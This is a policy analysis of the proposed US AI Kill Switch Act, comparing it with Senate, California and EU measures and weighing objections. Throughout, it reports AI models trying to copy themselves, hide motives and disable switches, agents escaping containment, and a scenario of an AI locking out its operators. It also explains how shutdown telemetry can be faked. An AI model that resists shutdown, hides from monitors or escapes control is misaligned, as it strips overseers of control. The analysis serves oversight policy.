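The bill covers an AI system if the computing power for developing it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. DHS would update both definitions annually, so it could widen or narrow the law without new legislation.

DHS could issue an emergency order after any of four kinds of incident: interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down; unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage; the system hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

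Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a model, or $20 million a day, would lose more revenue by shutting the model down than it would pay in penalties for defying the order. DHS could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

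### No method and no deadline

The bill does not specify a physical or cryptographic way to stop a system, whereas the federal rule for microwave ovens specifies the number of interlocks and how far a finger may reach. A circuit breaker, a revocable permission like Control Room's or an expiring chip licence might all qualify if DHS accepted them. Lawmakers have a good reason to avoid naming a technology that may soon be out of date, but the bill also doesn't define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference. If a company only stopped inference, programs an AI agent had already started might keep running, as they might with Control Room.

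CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. That deadline falls three months after the one for the compulsory rules, so companies might have to build their switches before they saw the guidance. The Brown University white paper criticizes policy proposals for settling who decides on a shutdown but not how to do it, and that criticism fits this bill well.

The shutdown method matters most if a system resists. Semafor notes that AI models have been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. The bill makes interference with a shutdown grounds for an emergency order, but it doesn't require a switch that works without the system's cooperation. A stop command that runs on the same servers as the model could apparently meet the bill's requirements.

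The bill also sets no time limit for the stop itself, unlike OpenAI's promise of 35 seconds. After an order, a company must preserve its records, notify users and confirm that it has obeyed "as soon as practicable".

A technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of its discovery. Under this clause, OpenAI could have avoided a penalty for the September failure of its automatic stop by repairing it in time. The clause is fair to companies that find and fix faults, but it gives them little reason to test their switches, because the 30 days begin only when somebody discovers the defect. DHS could correct this by requiring regular tests in its rules.

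### Proving that a system has stopped

After a company confirms that it has carried out an emergency order, DHS must check, and may do so through "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". Telemetry is data that machines send about their own operation. Enforcing the bill would therefore require both a way to stop a system and a way to prove that it stopped, though the bill doesn't mention interlocks or attestation.

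Each kind of check has a different weakness. Telemetry can reach DHS within seconds, but anyone who controls the machines may be able to falsify it, as the iLOBleed implant did when it reported updates that had never happened. Signed attestations would make the data harder to fake, especially if they came from sealed servers. An inspector can confirm with a power meter that the racks are off, but only after getting to the right building.

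Proving that a model has stopped is harder than proving that it is running. One good attestation can show that a particular machine has loaded the model, but to show that the model isn't running anywhere, DHS would need evidence about every machine that could hold a copy, including machines the company doesn't know about. Inspecting the company's own data centres would only show that the company had complied.

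The bill requires this check only after an order, so the first real test of a switch might come during an emergency. DHS could demand documents and investigate earlier, but would not have to.

A company under an order must also preserve the model's weights. This protects the evidence and allows a restart if DHS stopped the system by mistake, but someone must then guard the files. The bill has no procedure for ending an order or approving a restart. The international standard for emergency stops, by contrast, requires the stop to hold until someone deliberately resets it.

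### The incidents and companies it would miss

The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. The trade publication Broadband Breakfast notes in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) that the breach began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It also appears to cover only systems that a company offers to others, which might exclude an unreleased model.

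A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the models broke out, because the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. It is harder to argue that the second limit didn't apply. The agent that reached the internet in September was also still in training, so the bill might not have covered either of OpenAI's best-known containment failures. Congress could fix this by covering any model above the cost threshold from the start of training.

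Rep. Ted Lieu's office has also acknowledged that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines. Lieu did not rule out adding them to an alert system later. DHS would have to consider how companies distribute their weights when it updates the definitions, but changing the definitions would not let a developer switch off a copy on somebody else's computer.

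The rogue agent on rented servers in the Brown University paper probably wouldn't be covered either. The mid-sized firm running the agent is unlikely to earn $500 million from it. The company that licensed the underlying model to the firm might meet the revenue test, but it doesn't control the firm's machines.

### Many switches with different owners

Such a case calls for an order to whoever can stop the agent. Writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in November 2026, Feldgoise and colleagues describe kill switches at many levels, including chips, buildings, software and communications networks. They call the person or organisation with technical control at each level the "intervention owner", who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system.

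Each level has narrow and broad options. A network company could temporarily block one internet address or cut the connections between many. The right choice depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, its provider may only have to restrict that customer's access. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and more coordination between the companies that control those measures.

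The AI Kill Switch Act covers only part of this range. Its emergency orders go to the company that operates and sells the AI system, so DHS could not use them to make an internet carrier disconnect a building or a landlord open a breaker. The bill also requires DHS to consider rules that let companies slow a system down, disable one of its abilities or move users to an earlier version before shutting it down completely.

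Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches with the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants. Those systems act automatically, whereas under the bill an official must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an emergency order. Such an order would therefore be too slow to replace a company's own automatic stop.

### The Senate, California and the European Union

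Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, apparently S. 5417, which would leave shutdown decisions to companies. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the bill would require a kill switch in every advanced model sold in the United States. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay.

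Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, calls this the latest of several failed attempts to advance AI legislation. The objection blocked only the shortcut, so the bill could still go through the ordinary process. But its prospects looked poor even before Kennedy made his request, when Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected none of the chamber's AI bills to move.

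Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September that revived an idea from a bill he had vetoed in 2024. The order asked experts to consider a kill switch but didn't require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

The state published its recommendations two months later, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them. Companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Independent testers would examine models during training and development as well as after release.

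The recommendations would improve on the federal bill by having somebody check the shutdown procedure before an emergency and by including unreleased models, like those in OpenAI's incidents, in the testing. California has also recently passed laws creating independent AI verifiers and a register of AI auditors, who could do some of the checking and testing. But like the federal bill, the summary doesn't specify a shutdown method, and the recommendations were not law in December 2026.

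The European Union's AI Act is already law, and its Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which the Act mostly defines by their use, such as screening job applicants. The person overseeing such a system must, as appropriate, be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. This wording is close to the language of machine safety, and allows for the fact that an abrupt stop can be dangerous. Under the article, the button is for someone working with the system, not an official, and its design is left unspecified.

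| Measure | Who decides on a stop | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The company, or DHS in an emergency | The costliest commercial AI systems | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Advanced models sold in the US | Not passed; fast-track attempt blocked |
| California's recommendations | The company, or the state in an emergency | AI companies, including models in training | Proposals only |
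| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | High-risk uses | Law, but these duties do not yet apply |

Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu wants the House bill passed before this Congress ends in January. In November, House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post, which should help if he has to reintroduce the bill. Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could limit what California does. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting states keep stricter laws, but had not published new bill text by late November.

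### Objections to a compulsory switch

The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) takes its headline from a warning about superintelligent systems created in the United States. A British switch would do little about a model running in Virginia, but Britain could still require one for data centres on its own soil, which would be useful against a system that had not spread. The objection that models may run abroad has less force in the United States, where several of the leading developers are based.

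Some critics think a kill switch would make a disaster more likely. The Washington Examiner ran an opinion article titled *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*. Nvidia similarly objects that hackers would attack switches built into chips. A stolen stop command could shut down a service used by millions, much as one man with a hammer shut down a data centre at Folsom. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, however, DHS sends an order and the company's own staff carry it out, so an attacker would have to break into the company's controls or send a convincing fake order. Companies could reduce the risk of fake orders by agreeing in advance how to check that an order is genuine.

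The Washington Examiner article opens with a scenario, presented as science fiction, in which a rogue AI has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators. A stop command that needed those passwords would fail, but a circuit breaker would still work. The scenario is therefore a better argument for specifying an independent way to stop the AI than for having no switch.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a shutdown order could interrupt work at businesses that depend on the model, and TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* examines the risks for the managers who run company computer systems. In the Senate, Paul asked whether doctors would have to "build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis". The House bill's thresholds would exempt a small medical software company from this requirement,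 but its product would still stop working if it relied on a model that DHS had shut down.

The bill offers some protection against this. DHS must consider the danger to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, and may require companies to move users to a backup system. But its emergency orders only have to be proportionate to the incident, and that clause does not require officials to weigh what the shutdown itself would do to a hospital. Congress could add that requirement, and hospitals could keep a backup system ready, as they do for electricity.

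Others fear the government more than the AI. Charles (2026) exaggerates in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab* by claiming that the bill would let officials shut down AI "on a whim". DHS must first determine that an incident has occurred and must report to Congress on any order. The company can ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours and petition a federal appeals court within 60 days.

Those limits are weaker than they look. A company can ask DHS to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime, and the request counts as refused if DHS doesn't reply within five days. The definition of losing control also sets no minimum level of harm, so it might cover a coding agent that deleted a file against instructions. A court could still find a full shutdown disproportionate in that case, but customers would probably have lost their service by then.

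Kennedy's approach avoids this danger by leaving the switch with companies, but they may be reluctant to interrupt a service that earns them money. A stricter definition of losing control, faster court review, and published reasons for each order would reduce the risk of misuse without removing the government's power to act. The House bill exempts from freedom-of-information laws any nonpublic information that companies submit, which protects trade secrets but could leave outsiders unable to judge whether a shutdown was justified.
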